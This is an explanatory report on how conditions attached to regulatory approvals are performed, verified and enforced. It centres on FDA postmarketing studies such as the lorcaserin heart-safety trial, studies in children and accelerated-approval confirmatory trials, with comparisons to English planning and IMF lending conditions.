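# Whether conditions attached to approvals are verified and enforced

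## What a conditional approval is and how follow-through is measured

A conditional approval is an official permission that requires the recipient to do something afterwards, either once or for as long as the permission lasts. Regulators attach *approval conditions* to new drugs, building projects that destroy wetlands and, more recently, AI systems. Some AI developers set conditions for themselves, and auditors and bank supervisors do something similar when they accept a written plan to correct faults. Follow-through can be measured by whether the approved party does what the condition requires (*performance*), whether someone else checks (*verification*), and whether missing a condition has consequences (*enforcement*). A good record on one of these is weak evidence of a good record on the other two.

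### One drug trial in five steps

In June 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lorcaserin (Belviq), a weight-loss pill that curbs appetite by acting on a serotonin receptor. Older diet pills that worked through serotonin, such as fenfluramine, had damaged patients' heart valves, and nobody yet knew how several years of lorcaserin would affect people at high risk of heart trouble. As a condition of approval, the FDA required the maker to run a large heart-safety trial afterwards.

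Measuring follow-through starts with a written condition specific enough to check. FDA staff recorded the trial required for lorcaserin on a standard form, now in *Other Review(s)* (FDA, 2012), a part of the approval file. The trial had to compare lorcaserin with placebo in obese people with heart disease or several risk factors for it, count heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and include repeated ultrasound scans of the heart. The maker owed a protocol by 31 March 2013, a completed trial by 31 December 2017 and a final report by 31 December 2018. Anyone with the form could later check whether the company had complied. If FDA had asked only for "continued attention to cardiac safety", the condition would have looked just as solid in a list, and the problem would have emerged only when somebody tried to prove a breach. *Use of planning conditions* (2014), the government's guidance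 to English planning authorities, addresses this problem by requiring every condition to pass six tests, including being "precise" and "enforceable". An authority should not use a condition that fails, even if the developer offers it. *Planning Conditions Webinar Slides* (Board and Smith, 2026) confirms that the six tests still applied in January 2026.

The company then has to carry out the study. Arena Pharmaceuticals, which had applied for the approval, hoped to start the trial by mid-2013, according to FDAnews' *Arena's Belviq Avoids a REMS, But Saddled With Six Postmarket Studies* (2012). The 12,000-patient trial enrolled its first patients in January 2014 and ended in June 2018, about six months after the date on the form. It is hard to spot early on that a company won't carry out a study, because FDA lists any study that hasn't begun as "pending" until its planned start date passes,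 whether or not the company intends to begin it.

The next step is reporting. According to the question-and-answer page of FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a company with an open condition must send in a status report every year until the agency closes the matter in writing. For safety studies that the law requires, failing to send the report is itself a violation. When a company fails to report, the public database notes that it gave no explanation of the study's status. For lorcaserin, *Cardiovascular Safety of Lorcaserin in Overweight or Obese Patients* (Bohula, Wiviott and colleagues, 2018) reported major heart events in 2.0 percent of lorcaserin patients a year and 2.1 percent of placebo patients. The hazard ratio (the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.14, well under FDA's limit of 1.4.

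Eisai, which paid for the trial and came to hold the approval, collected the data, and an academic group analysed them. The group found no significant difference in serious adverse events overall. *Weight-Loss Drug Lorcaserin Clears Cardiovascular Safety Hurdle* (2018), on the cardiology news site TCTMD, reported "no signal of cancer". To an outsider at that point, the condition appeared to have been met and the results looked good.

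FDA's reviewers went through the trial results themselves. Nearly seventeen months after publication, with the review still under way, the agency issued a warning, *Safety clinical trial shows possible increased risk of cancer with weight-loss medicine* (2020). A month later, FDA (2020) gave the final count: 462 patients on lorcaserin had cancer (7.7 percent), against 423 on placebo (7.1 percent), and the gap widened the longer people took the drug. According to the medical review *Obesity, diabetes, and cancer*, the excess was not statistically significant, but FDA nonetheless judged that the risks now outweighed the benefits. If nobody outside the company and its research partners had gone back to the data, the public record would have stayed as it was in 2018, and the failure to verify would have looked like success from outside.

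The last step is enforcement, which means a consequence that a regulator imposes because a condition was not carried out, anything from a warning letter to loss of the approval. Lorcaserin never reached this step, because Eisai had carried out the trial. FDA asked Eisai to take the drug off the market because of what the trial found, and Eisai agreed the same day. *Eisai, Inc.; Withdrawal of Approval of Two New Drug Application for BELVIQ* (2020) formally ended the approval on 17 September 2020. If a company skips its trial and the regulator does not act, the approval stays valid and the pill remains in pharmacies, where customers see nothing to distinguish it from a pill whose maker met all its obligations.

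### Conditions and preconditions

A *precondition* is something that the applicant must do, and the regulator must check, before permission is given. Lorcaserin faced both a precondition and a post-approval condition on cardiovascular risk. Citeline's *FDA Clears Belviq With Post Hoc Finding Of Less Than Double Placebo* reports that FDA allowed sales once the existing trials made a doubling of that risk unlikely (the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was below 2.0), and left the full outcomes trial for later. The distinction was less clear for heart valve risk. FDA had asked for data that would rule out a relative risk above 1.5, but the pooled trials gave an estimate of 1.16 with an upper bound of 1.67. FDA staff cited this shortfall on the form for the post-approval trial, so a request that had not been met before approval became a matter to investigate afterwards.

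An unmet precondition blocks approval, so the applicant has every reason to hurry. But when an approval condition is unmet, the product is already on sale and stays there unless the regulator finds out, builds a case and acts.

Some arrangements fall between preconditions and approval conditions. The International Monetary Fund lends to governments on conditions, and its *Guidelines on Conditionality* distinguish "prior actions", which a government takes before the fund approves a loan or completes a review, from "performance criteria", which it must meet later to draw more money. Because IMF loans mostly arrive in instalments, the fund still has money to withhold when a later condition comes due, whereas a drug regulator that has granted full marketing approval has nothing left to withhold. English planners can also grant permission with a pre-commencement condition, which the developer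 must meet before it starts building. This is legally an approval condition, but in practice it works as a precondition for building. The guidance reserves it for matters so basic that the authority would otherwise have to refuse permission.

In England, a condition that requires the planning authority to approve a developer's details can be discharged even if nobody at the authority has formed a view on them. If the authority is slow to decide whether the details satisfy the condition, the developer can serve a notice, and if the authority still hasn't decided by the date in the notice, the law treats its approval as given. *Use of planning conditions* calls this "deemed discharge". Some kinds of condition are exempt.

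### Promising an action and promising a result

Some conditions require an action, and others require a result. The IMF guidelines call these "actions-based" and "outcomes-based". Eisai promised to run a trial, which is an action, so it could meet its condition in full even if the trial showed that lorcaserin was unsafe. A developer may agree to dig and plant a wetland, or may agree that in five years the site will have a wetland that holds water and supports the right plants. A company may agree to install a safeguard, or agree that some risk will fall.

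Actions are far easier to verify than results. An inspector can see, usually soon, that the planting took place or that the software filter is switched on. Results take longer to appear and depend on things nobody controls, such as rainfall, which is one reason the fund limits its conditions to matters "reasonably within the member's direct or indirect control". But the public mostly cares about results. A regime could accurately report that developers kept nearly every promise to plant, yet have very few working wetlands. Anyone comparing compliance rates therefore needs to know what each one counts as compliance.

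### Why regulators approve before everything is done

FDA staff who want to schedule a study for after approval must justify that timing on that same form. The reasons printed there cover most of the general arguments for conditional approval. They include an unmet need, a life-threatening illness, a need for long-term data, and a study that is only feasible once the drug is on the market.

The most obvious benefit of conditional approval is earlier access. Patients get a treatment, or a town gets housing, years sooner than if every question had to be settled first. English guidance says that a good condition lets a project go ahead that the authority would otherwise have had to refuse.

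Some evidence also comes only from use. Consumer Reports' *Belviq drug facts* warned that important side effects may emerge once more people take a new drug, including some who have other illnesses and take other medicines. Planners face a similar problem and can grant permission for a limited period as a "trial run" to see how a development affects its surroundings. When the period ends, there is no presumption in favour of granting the developer further permission.

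Even a prudent delay has drawbacks. If FDA had required the heart trial before approval, and the trial had run on the same timetable, nobody could have bought lorcaserin before the second half of 2018.

Europe offers a rough comparison for judging how far these reasons apply to lorcaserin. Its regulator thought approval unlikely, citing possible cancers among other harms, and the drug did not go on sale there, according to the American College of Cardiology's *CAMELLIA-TIMI 61* (2018). Yet 985 of the trial's 12,000 patients were in Europe, according to Bohula and colleagues. The trial needed thousands of people to take the pill for years, but evidently the pill did not have to be on sale where they lived. US approval may instead have provided a commercial reason to pay for the trial. Europeans went without a modest benefit (trial patients on lorcaserin lost 2.8 kg more than those on placebo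 in the first year) and avoided whatever cancer risk there was. Their regulator's decision looks better in hindsight, but if the cancer counts had been equal in both groups, the same caution would have looked like years of needless waiting.

### Four traps in the statistics

Official figures on follow-through usually sort conditions into status categories, and the names of the categories mislead.

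FDA's "on schedule" category covers studies that are pending, ongoing or submitted, according to Physician's Weekly. It therefore includes studies that have not yet enrolled patients and studies whose reports the agency is still reviewing. When conditions are recent, nearly all of them can be on schedule before any has been fulfilled.

A closed condition has not necessarily been met. FDA closes a condition as "fulfilled" when it accepts the final report as meeting the terms, or as "released" when it excuses the company because the study is no longer feasible or would no longer provide useful information. A release can be justified, but it is not a completed study. PharmTech's *FDA Reports on Status of Postmarketing Requirements and Postmarketing Commitments* (2024) combined the two categories when it reported that companies had "successfully completed or released" most of their obligations,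 although only FDA can release a company from an obligation. It is also hard to check later how a condition was closed, because FDA's website shows closed items for at most a year.

Deadlines can be generous, and they can change. The FDA measures delay against the original schedule, which guards against moved deadlines, but it assesses each phase of a study separately, so a trial that fell behind in recruiting patients is no longer labelled "delayed" if its next phase runs on time. In England, a developer can apply to have a condition changed or removed. The IMF's board can waive a missed criterion if it believes the programme will succeed anyway. None of this is improper, but it means that a high on-time rate may reflect lenient deadlines.

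A missing record is the hardest to interpret. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes compliance histories for industrial sites, and the entries often come from inspections or from officials reading a site's own reports, according to EPA's *Detailed Facility Report Data Dictionary*. A blank history may mean that the site is clean or that nobody visited it. It may also mean that a state found a violation and didn't report it to EPA, since EPA's *Known Data Problems* says states differed widely in how much they shared. Records can also understate progress. The reports page of FDA's *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows that when outside consultants checked the agency's backlog of older studies, many that the database had listed as not yet started were further along, including some with final reports already submitted.

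Suppose a regulator has attached 100 conditions to its approvals over ten years. Under their original deadlines, 80 are now due and 20 are not yet due.

| Where the condition stands today | Number | No recorded breach | Closed | Verified as done | Verified as done by the original deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done and verified by the original deadline | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Done and verified, after the regulator moved the deadline | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
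| Dropped by the regulator | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Open, original deadline still ahead | 20 | 20 | left out | left out | left out |
| Open, original deadline passed but moved | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open and overdue | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No record | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Compliance rate** | | **90 of 100: 90%** | **40 of 80: 50%** | **28 of 80: 35%** | **16 of 80: 20%** |

The 90 percent rate reflects all four errors because it includes unfinished work, dropped conditions, moved deadlines and empty files. Counting only closed conditions, as a share of those that have come due, removes the unfinished work and empty files and lowers the rate to 50 percent. Removing the dropped conditions lowers it to 35 percent, and applying the original deadlines lowers it to 20 percent.

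The right figure depends partly on the question. The 35 percent shows how much of the promised work exists, and the 20 percent is the figure to use when planning around the promised dates. It's also reasonable to leave out the dropped conditions, on the view that a pointless study is no loss, which gives 28 of 68, or 41 percent. If the companies did all the work that the ten empty files should document, the 35 percent should be 47.5 percent, but the regulator can't find out without going to look.

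## Studies that drug makers owe after US approval

FDA publishes enough about the studies drug makers owe to replace many of those invented numbers with real ones. On 30 September 2024, 402 companies owed at least one study, across 826 approvals, according to FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024. Companies eventually finish most of these studies, though often years late, and FDA appears never to have fined anyone for missing a deadline.

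### How FDA sets and closes an obligation

A *postmarketing requirement* is a study that US law requires a company to carry out after approval. A *postmarketing commitment* is a study that the company has agreed to in writing but that the law does not require. FDA can add either kind at the time of approval or later.

More than half of the open requirements concern safety. FDA can demand a study of a known serious risk, signs of one, or one not yet seen that the data make plausible. Most of the rest are studies in children, which FDA can require under the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003. It usually lets companies do these later because the drug is ready for adults before testing in children is finished. Makers of drugs with accelerated approval, which FDA grants on an indirect measure of benefit, must run a trial to confirm that benefit. FDA approves a handful of drugs on animal data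 because testing them on people would be unethical or impractical. Their makers must do a human study if an emergency ever makes one possible, and until then the study stays "pending" with nobody at fault.

As with lorcaserin, each obligation normally has dates for the final protocol, the completed study and the final report. The company must report on the obligation's status every year, within 60 days of the anniversary of the approval, until FDA closes the obligation as fulfilled or released.

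Companies also have to report on commitments, but FDA's penalties apply only to requirements. Reporting doesn't guarantee that outsiders can follow what happens. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society covered a study of commitments attached to drugs approved between 2009 and 2012. The study found that of 27 promised trials that companies had to report on, 12 were neither closed nor up to date in FDA's public databases.

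### What Congress added in 2007

Before 2007, FDA could require a study after approval only for accelerated approvals, for deferred research in children and for drugs approved on animal data. For any other drug, it had to ask the company to agree to a safety study. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act (FDAAA), signed on 27 September 2007, let FDA require safety studies at approval or later, when new information about a serious risk emerged.

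The act also made the timetable enforceable. A company that breaks it can be fined up to $250,000 per violation, and more if the violation continues, according to FDA's *Notice to Industry*. FDA can also treat the drug as "misbranded", a legal status that exposes it to seizure or a court injunction. The agency promised in the same notice to "vigorously enforce" the requirements.

A company can avoid penalties by showing good cause for missing a study deadline. FDA still lists the study as delayed, so a count of delayed studies will overstate the number of violations.

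The FDA's power to fine drug makers matters because its older threat, taking the drug off the market, was hard to believe. In FDAnews' *Critics: FDA Should Enforce Penalties for Postmarket Study Delays*, Jenkins, an FDA official, said the agency would consider withdrawal in a "really serious case". Lurie, a critic, replied that companies knew this would never happen and kept missing their obligations. A fine penalizes the company without taking a useful drug away from patients.

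Relying on drug makers to do this research voluntarily would probably not work. They rarely ran further trials in a drug's original approved use unless they had a requirement or commitment to do so, according to a study described in *Study Finds Few Voluntary Postapproval Trials for First Approved Indication* (Mezher, 2019). Even a badly enforced obligation may therefore produce evidence that would not otherwise exist.

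### Seventeen reviews of one backlog

FDAAA also required FDA to review every study still open when the law was signed and to report to Congress each year on which ones "require revision or should be eliminated". Because FDA has kept returning to the same studies, these reviews are the best long record of follow-through on drug approvals. After FDA removed duplicates and added missing entries, its drug centre had 1,553 of these studies. The counts below come from FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*.

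| Review | Fulfilled | Released | Final report with FDA, still open | Otherwise open | Status unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 209 | 47 | 565 | 661 | 69 | 1,551 |
| Third | 701 | 191 | 197 | 461 | 0 | 1,550 |
| Sixth | 953 | 302 | 63 | 237 | 0 | 1,555 |
| Tenth (end of 2017) | 1,076 | 392 | 22 | 63 | 0 | 1,553 |
| Seventeenth (end of 2024) | 1,119 | 406 | 9 | 19 | 0 | 1,553 |

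FDA correctly reports that 98 percent of the backlog is closed, but that figure includes both the 1,119 studies that companies fulfilled (72 percent) and the 406 that FDA released them from (26 percent). The remaining 28 studies were still open more than seventeen years after the law passed, and 14 of those were behind schedule.

The first row of the table shows that in more than a third of cases the company had already sent in its final report and the matter was still open, so much of the backlog was awaiting action by FDA. The outside consultants who corrected the agency's database cut the share of studies listed as pending from 63 percent to 14 percent, according to FDA. Much of the rapid progress between the first and third reviews probably came from FDA working through reports it already had. Progress then became very slow, with only 43 more studies fulfilled between the end of 2017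 and the end of 2024.

FDA releases drug makers from some required studies because the drug is no longer approved. It can also have good reasons to drop a study as unfeasible or no longer useful. *Landscape of Post-Marketing Requirements Under the Pediatric Research Equity Act for Antibiotics* (Selig, Aminu and colleagues, 2025) describes how FDA dropped further study of the antibiotic telavancin in children under six with skin infections because other antibiotics offered them a better balance of benefit and risk. Enrolling these children in a trial just to complete the register would have been wrong. FDA also dropped a study of another antibiotic, ceftaroline, in the spinal fluid of newborns because it did not consider the study feasible.

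Other releases from required studies are harder to judge. FDA approved rolapitant, a drug for nausea after chemotherapy, in 2015 and required two studies in children. It modified them in 2019 and dropped them in 2020 without a public explanation, according to *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025).

FDA can also release a company from a study requirement because it has replaced that requirement with a revised one. In fiscal 2024, the agency closed 237 requirements, of which companies had fulfilled 156. It released 62 because the study was no longer feasible or the drug had been withdrawn, and 19 because it had issued revised requirements. Some of the 406 releases in the backlog may also be replacements, but the seventeenth review does not count these separately. At the ninth review, FDA found that it had mistakenly recorded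 12 released studies as fulfilled.

FDA's biologics centre had a much smaller backlog than the drug centre, with 83 studies. It released companies from only two of them and counted 75 as fulfilled. FDA does not explain why the two centres differed.

The 72 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many old promises produced a finished study, but a poor guide to how reliable new ones are. Any count of studies open on a single day will include too many slow ones, because those finished quickly are no longer open. All these obligations also predate FDA's power to require ordinary safety studies. The table doesn't show whether studies were on time either, since it counts a study that arrived ten years late as fulfilled.

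### What "on schedule" covers

According to FDA, 70 percent of open requirements (1,147 of 1,636) and 80 percent of open commitments (307 of 386) were on schedule in September 2024.

FDA's table gives a 2024 total of 1,636 requirements, made up of 1,196 on conventional drugs and 440 on biologics. The 2007 backlog was also 1,636 studies, with 1,553 at the drug centre and 83 at the biologics centre. The match is a coincidence rather than a copying error, and only 34 studies from that backlog were still open by 2024. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026), a trade press article, repeats the 2024 total but wrongly describes the individual requirements as applications for approval.

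Of the 1,147 requirements on schedule, more than half (616) were still pending. The share of requirements behind schedule varied a lot with the legal basis for requiring the study.

| Ground for the requirement | Open | Behind schedule or stopped early | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (2007 law) | 885 | 218 | 25% |
| Studies in children | 620 | 252 | 41% |
| Accelerated approval | 113 | 19 | 17% |
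| Approval on animal data | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| **All open requirements** | **1,636** | **489** | **30%** |

Even the 41 percent figure for studies in children makes companies look more punctual than they are. FDA normally judges a study against its original deadline, even after granting an extension, but for studies in children the extended deadline replaces the original. A company can therefore be years behind its first deadline and still count as on schedule.

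Companies do not always send the annual reports that are supposed to keep this information current. Of the 750 reports due in fiscal 2024, 583 (78 percent) arrived on time, 66 (9 percent) arrived late, and 101 (13 percent) did not arrive during the year. When a report is missing, FDA classifies the study by the latest information it has, so some of the "on schedule" labels may be based on old information.

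Following all the requirements from one year is a better test. FDA set 316 in fiscal 2018. By September 2024, six to seven years later, companies had fulfilled 112 (35 percent) and FDA had released them from 64 (20 percent). Another 75 (24 percent) were delayed, and the remaining 65 were pending, under way on time or awaiting FDA's decision on a final report. Fulfilled requirements were not a majority for fiscal 2018 or any later year that the report covers, although FDA introduces these numbers with the statement that most requirements from the earlier years "were fulfilled".

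Companies did much better on commitments, the studies that no law obliged them to do. Of 100 commitments from fiscal 2018, they had fulfilled 69. The comparison suggests that a study's difficulty matters more to whether it gets done than its legal status. Requirements include hundreds of studies in children, which are hard to run, and FDA may well use commitments for smaller questions. Because of these differences, the comparison is not good evidence that legal force makes companies slower.

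A 2017 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* counted 54 percent of obligations from 2009 and 2010 as completed after five to six years, and 20 percent as not started. FDA officials replied that 88 percent of requirements were on schedule, according to Mezher (2017), in *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies*. They fairly objected to the 20 percent figure, because it included released and terminated studies, some of which might have begun. But their 88 percent figure did not show how many studies companies had finished.

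### Two studies that seem to disagree

In July 2026, Maximilian Siebert and colleagues published some of the most encouraging numbers. Among 370 drugs that the FDA approved from 2016 to 2023, they found 59 for which companies owed safety or efficacy trials, 88 trials in all. Companies had completed 76 of these trials (86 percent) by the end of 2023, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*. They had published results for 67 of the 76.

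Nine months earlier, McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025) reported in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* that 65 of 137 required studies in children (47 percent) fell behind schedule at some point. They followed the studies, which were for drugs approved between 2015 and 2019, to the end of 2024.

Both results can be true, because a trial can be delayed and then completed. If all 65 delayed studies had eventually finished, McGonigle and Bourgeois would still have reported a delay rate of 47 percent, and someone counting completions would have reported a completion rate of 100 percent.

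The samples also differ. Siebert and colleagues included trials in adults, which tend to finish on time more often than trials in children. Their 88 trials are also a small part of what companies owed. They counted 59 drugs with any obligation among 370 approvals, while McGonigle and Bourgeois found 62 drugs with required studies in children among only 220. The 88 trials almost certainly leave out most studies that were not yet due, since 59 percent of the requirements FDA set in fiscal 2023 were still pending a year later. So the 86 percent describes a selected group of trials and can't be generalized to every study FDA requires.

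McGonigle and colleagues assembled a larger cohort of required studies in children, covering drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. The original due date had passed for 222 of these studies by the end of 2024. Companies had submitted results for 54 of the 222 (24 percent) by their original due date and for 122 (55 percent) in total. Over half of the 222 had received an extension or been replaced by a study with a later deadline, and the due date moved by 2.9 years on average. An earlier analysis of newer drugs found that 28 percent of studies were complete, but its median follow-up was 5.6 years, compared with 9.1 in the larger cohort. Because these studies take so long, a completion rate is hard to interpret without the length of follow-up.

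These delays affect what doctors can read on drug labels. Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 had information from the required research added to their labels. New approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label. Findings that a drug was unsafe or did not work in children took an average of 8.3 years, though only seven drugs were in that group. In the meantime, doctors could keep prescribing those drugs to children without a warning on the label.

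Some of the delay comes from the difficulty of recruiting children and has little to do with bad faith. Few children have any given disease, and parents may see no reason to enter a child in a randomised trial when a doctor can already prescribe the drug. Approving a drug before the study is done can therefore make the study harder to run.

A company's finances also affect whether it completes required studies. Selig and colleagues found that large companies had completed 22 of 24 required antibiotic studies in children, while small and medium-sized companies had completed 2 of 20. They cite estimates that such studies cost $25 million to $75 million per antibiotic, while sales in the first nine quarters may range from almost nothing to $80 million. The sample is small, and several of the researchers work for an antibiotic maker, Melinta Therapeutics, and have an interest in lighter requirements.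 Still, the gap is so wide that regulators should probably consider a company's finances when deciding how far to trust its promise to complete a study.

### Letters and fines

When a company misses a deadline without good cause, FDA usually writes to it. Public warning letters over missed safety studies are rare. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Warns Company for Failing to Complete Postmarket Requirement*, counted three by early 2019, more than eleven years after FDAAA became law.

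The first went to Merck in 2012 for missing milestone dates in a study of its diabetes drugs Januvia and Janumet. The second went to Perrigo in 2018 over a testosterone gel. Other makers of testosterone products had formed a consortium to run the study together, but Perrigo decided not to join and did not start its own. After FDA told Perrigo it had missed the protocol deadline, the company asked the agency to waive the requirement, citing an "undue financial burden", according to RAPS.

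FDA sent the third warning letter in January 2019 to Lymol Medical, which sold sterile talc, a powder that doctors put into the chest to stop fluid collecting around the lungs. FDA knew that the talc contained lead and had required Lymol to assess how much. This was a far smaller task than Eisai's heart trial, but Lymol had not done it. In August 2018 FDA had given the company 30 days to explain why, and Lymol did not reply. In the warning letter, FDA threatened a fine.

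As far as the public record shows, FDA has never fined Lymol or anyone else for a missed postmarketing study. In September 2017 an FDA spokesperson, Tralisa Colby, told Mezher that the agency had never fined a company for failing to follow a postmarketing requirement, which settles the matter for the first ten years. The evidence since then is weaker. The fiscal 2024 report mentions FDA's enforcement powers and records no fines, but it covers the progress of studies and has no section on penalties.

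Studies in children have a separate system. If a company misses the final deadline, the law requires FDA to send a noncompliance letter and later publish it with the company's reply. McGonigle and Bourgeois found letters for only 9 of the 65 delayed studies. FDA cannot send one until the final report is overdue, and an extension pushes that date back, so some of the other 56 studies may not have qualified for a letter. A study can therefore miss its early milestones for years before FDA is allowed to send even a letter.

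Companies later completed two of the nine studies that drew a public letter from FDA. The other seven were still delayed a median of 4.1 years after the letter. Nine cases without a comparison group are not enough to conclude that letters have no effect, especially since FDA presumably writes about the most troubled studies.

Until 2026, FDA could do little after sending the letter. The law barred it from fining or prosecuting anyone, or withdrawing the drug's approval, over a missed study in children. It could treat the drug as misbranded and go to court to seize it or stop its sale, but that would have taken the medicine away from adults because it had not been tested in children.

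On 3 February 2026, Congress lifted the bar on fining companies for missed studies in children (Karst 2026, *The Dark Side of PREA*). Before fining a company, FDA must send it a letter, allow 45 days for a reply and then decide that the company showed a "lack of due diligence". It cannot fine a company for a drug no longer on the market, and it still cannot withdraw a drug's approval over a missed study. The agency must now list any fines in its reports to Congress, with the drug, the company and the amount.

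Fines may not apply to old failures. The House-passed version of the change, in U.S. Congress' *Mikaela Naylon Give Kids a Chance Act*, allowed fines only for failures at least 180 days after enactment, which would mean from 2 August 2026. Under that wording, a company that missed its final deadline in 2020 could probably argue that its failure came too early to be fined.

Fines also may not change much. The House bill put studies in children under the same penalty clause as safety studies, which caps the first fine for a single violation at $250,000. That is 1 percent of the low estimate for the cost of testing an antibiotic in children. Penalties can grow if the company still does nothing, which adds some pressure, but a company weighing only the first fine against the cost of the study would pay the fine. A fine also would not help a small company that cannot afford the study.

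Karst also suggests that a company might be able to avoid the requirement by seeking approval for a generic copy of its own product, since generic drugs are exempt from the law on studies in children. The company would then ask FDA to withdraw the original approval and keep selling the drug under its old brand name. Karst knows of no company that has done this, but FDA officials told Karst years ago that the agency would probably accept such an application for review if it came with its own data, and that approval would be a policy question.

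## Accelerated approval and the trials meant to confirm it

Most postmarketing studies add detail about a drug that FDA already believes works. After an accelerated approval, the company must still run the trial meant to show whether the drug helps patients at all. Companies eventually run most of these trials, and about a fifth of the cancer uses approved this way have since lost approval. But a drug can stay on sale for years after its trial falls behind schedule or fails, and many of the trials that FDA accepts as confirmation don't show that patients live longer.

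### From surrogate to full approval

FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, in response to the AIDS crisis, for serious diseases with few treatments. A drug normally has to improve a *clinical endpoint*, meaning how patients feel or function or how long they live, and measuring that can take years. A *surrogate endpoint* is an earlier measurement, such as a blood test or a scan, that stands in for the clinical one. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that FDA gives ordinary approval on some surrogates that have a strong record of predicting clinical results, such as lower LDL cholesterol. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit.

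Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. Typically, a company gives its drug to perhaps 130 patients, usually with no comparison group, and measures the *response rate*, the share whose tumours shrink. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so doctors can credit the drug. FDA then approves the drug for one *indication*, a particular disease in a particular kind of patient, on the condition that the company runs a *confirmatory trial*. This trial normally assigns patients at random to the new drug or existing treatment and compares how long they live, or how long they go before the cancer grows. If the trial succeeds, FDA converts the approval to a full one. If it fails or never takes place, FDA can withdraw the indication, though the drug often stays on sale for others.

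FDA first gave HIV drugs accelerated approval because they lowered the amount of virus in the blood. Over time, researchers established that this measurement predicted whether a drug worked, so HIV drugs no longer needed accelerated approval, an FDA official told The Cancer Letter (2022).

### Why a drug on sale is harder to test

Confirmatory trials have the same recruiting problem as required studies in children, because doctors can already prescribe the drug. FDA's Gautam Mehta told The Cancer Letter that patients may not want to risk being assigned to the control group.

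Companies often run the confirmatory trial in patients at an earlier stage of the disease, who are easier to enroll because they can't yet get the drug by prescription. The drug may also do more good at that stage. But the trial then leaves some doubt about whether the drug helps the patients for whom FDA first approved it. Edward Cliff, senior author on one of the main studies of the pathway, said in a press briefing that companies were increasingly testing a different indication or population, OncLive reported.

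A company also has less reason to hurry after approval, because it is already earning money from the drug and a failed trial could end those sales. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, another FDA official, said companies often treated the second trial as "almost an afterthought".

The simplest remedy is to enrol patients in the confirmatory trial before the drug goes on sale. FDA officials have also suggested using a single trial for both accelerated approval and confirmation. The agency would grant accelerated approval based on an early look at how many tumours had shrunk, and the same patients would stay in the trial until researchers could compare survival.

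### How many trials are late

FDA's drug centre granted accelerated approval to 278 applications from 1992 to 2021, and 104 of them still had unfinished confirmatory trials in May 2022, according to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Thirty-five of the 104 (34 percent) had at least one trial past its original planned completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late.

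Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs behind those 35 applications. This shows that a drug can sell widely even when its trial is late. The total does not measure waste, because some of the drugs may work well and it appears to include spending from before their trials fell behind.

The most recent count is smaller. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* (2026) found 24 overdue requirements in FDA's public database in January 2026. The median delay was about 4.6 months, and delays ranged from one day to 59 months. Seven requirements were more than a year late. The number of Americans eligible for each affected drug ranged from about 334, for a rare soft-tissue cancer treatment, to more than 33,000, for the lung cancer drug adagrasib.

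The counts of 35 and 24 overdue trials can't be compared to show a decline because they were made differently. The inspector general counted applications, any of which may carry several requirements, and used the date for completing the trial. Dardouri and DiStefano counted individual requirements, used the later date for submitting the final report, and also covered FDA's biologics centre. Most importantly, they did not report how many requirements were open in total, so their count can't be turned into a rate. An overdue trial can also drop out of such a count because the drug has left the market. The nearest thing to a current rate is still FDA's own figure of 17 percent for September 2024.

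### What became of the approvals

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) traced 167 cancer indications that the FDA approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 (61 percent) had converted to full approval, 31 (19 percent) had lost approval and 34 (20 percent) were still pending.

An approval can be withdrawn even when the company kept its promise to do further research. Of the 31 withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit and 10 were for concerns about safety or effectiveness. In many of these cases, the company did the research and the results were unfavorable, so the withdrawal was how the process is supposed to work. The other nine indications lost approval because confirmatory data never arrived. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (Ronnebaum, 2026) found a similar share across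 all diseases. Of 37 withdrawals with published details, 27 percent happened because nobody had run the confirmatory trial.

China formally adopted a similar system in 2020. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers cancer drugs that each country had approved by August 2025 based on trials without a comparison group.

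| Group | Indications | Converted | Still pending | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, all | 161 | 71 (44%) | 67 (42%) | 23 (14%) |
| China, all | 105 | 25 (24%) | 78 (74%) | 2 (2%) |
| Approved in both: US outcome | 38 | 12 (32%) | 22 (58%) | 4 (11%) |
| Approved in both: China outcome | 38 | 11 (29%) | 26 (68%) | 1 (3%) |

The first two rows compare a programme more than thirty years old with China's, which is about five years old, and this makes China look much slower to settle its approvals. Among the 38 indications that both countries approved, the difference is small and not statistically significant. The median time to conversion was shorter in China (826 days against 1,069), but this too reflects the programme's age, because only the fast trials have had time to finish.

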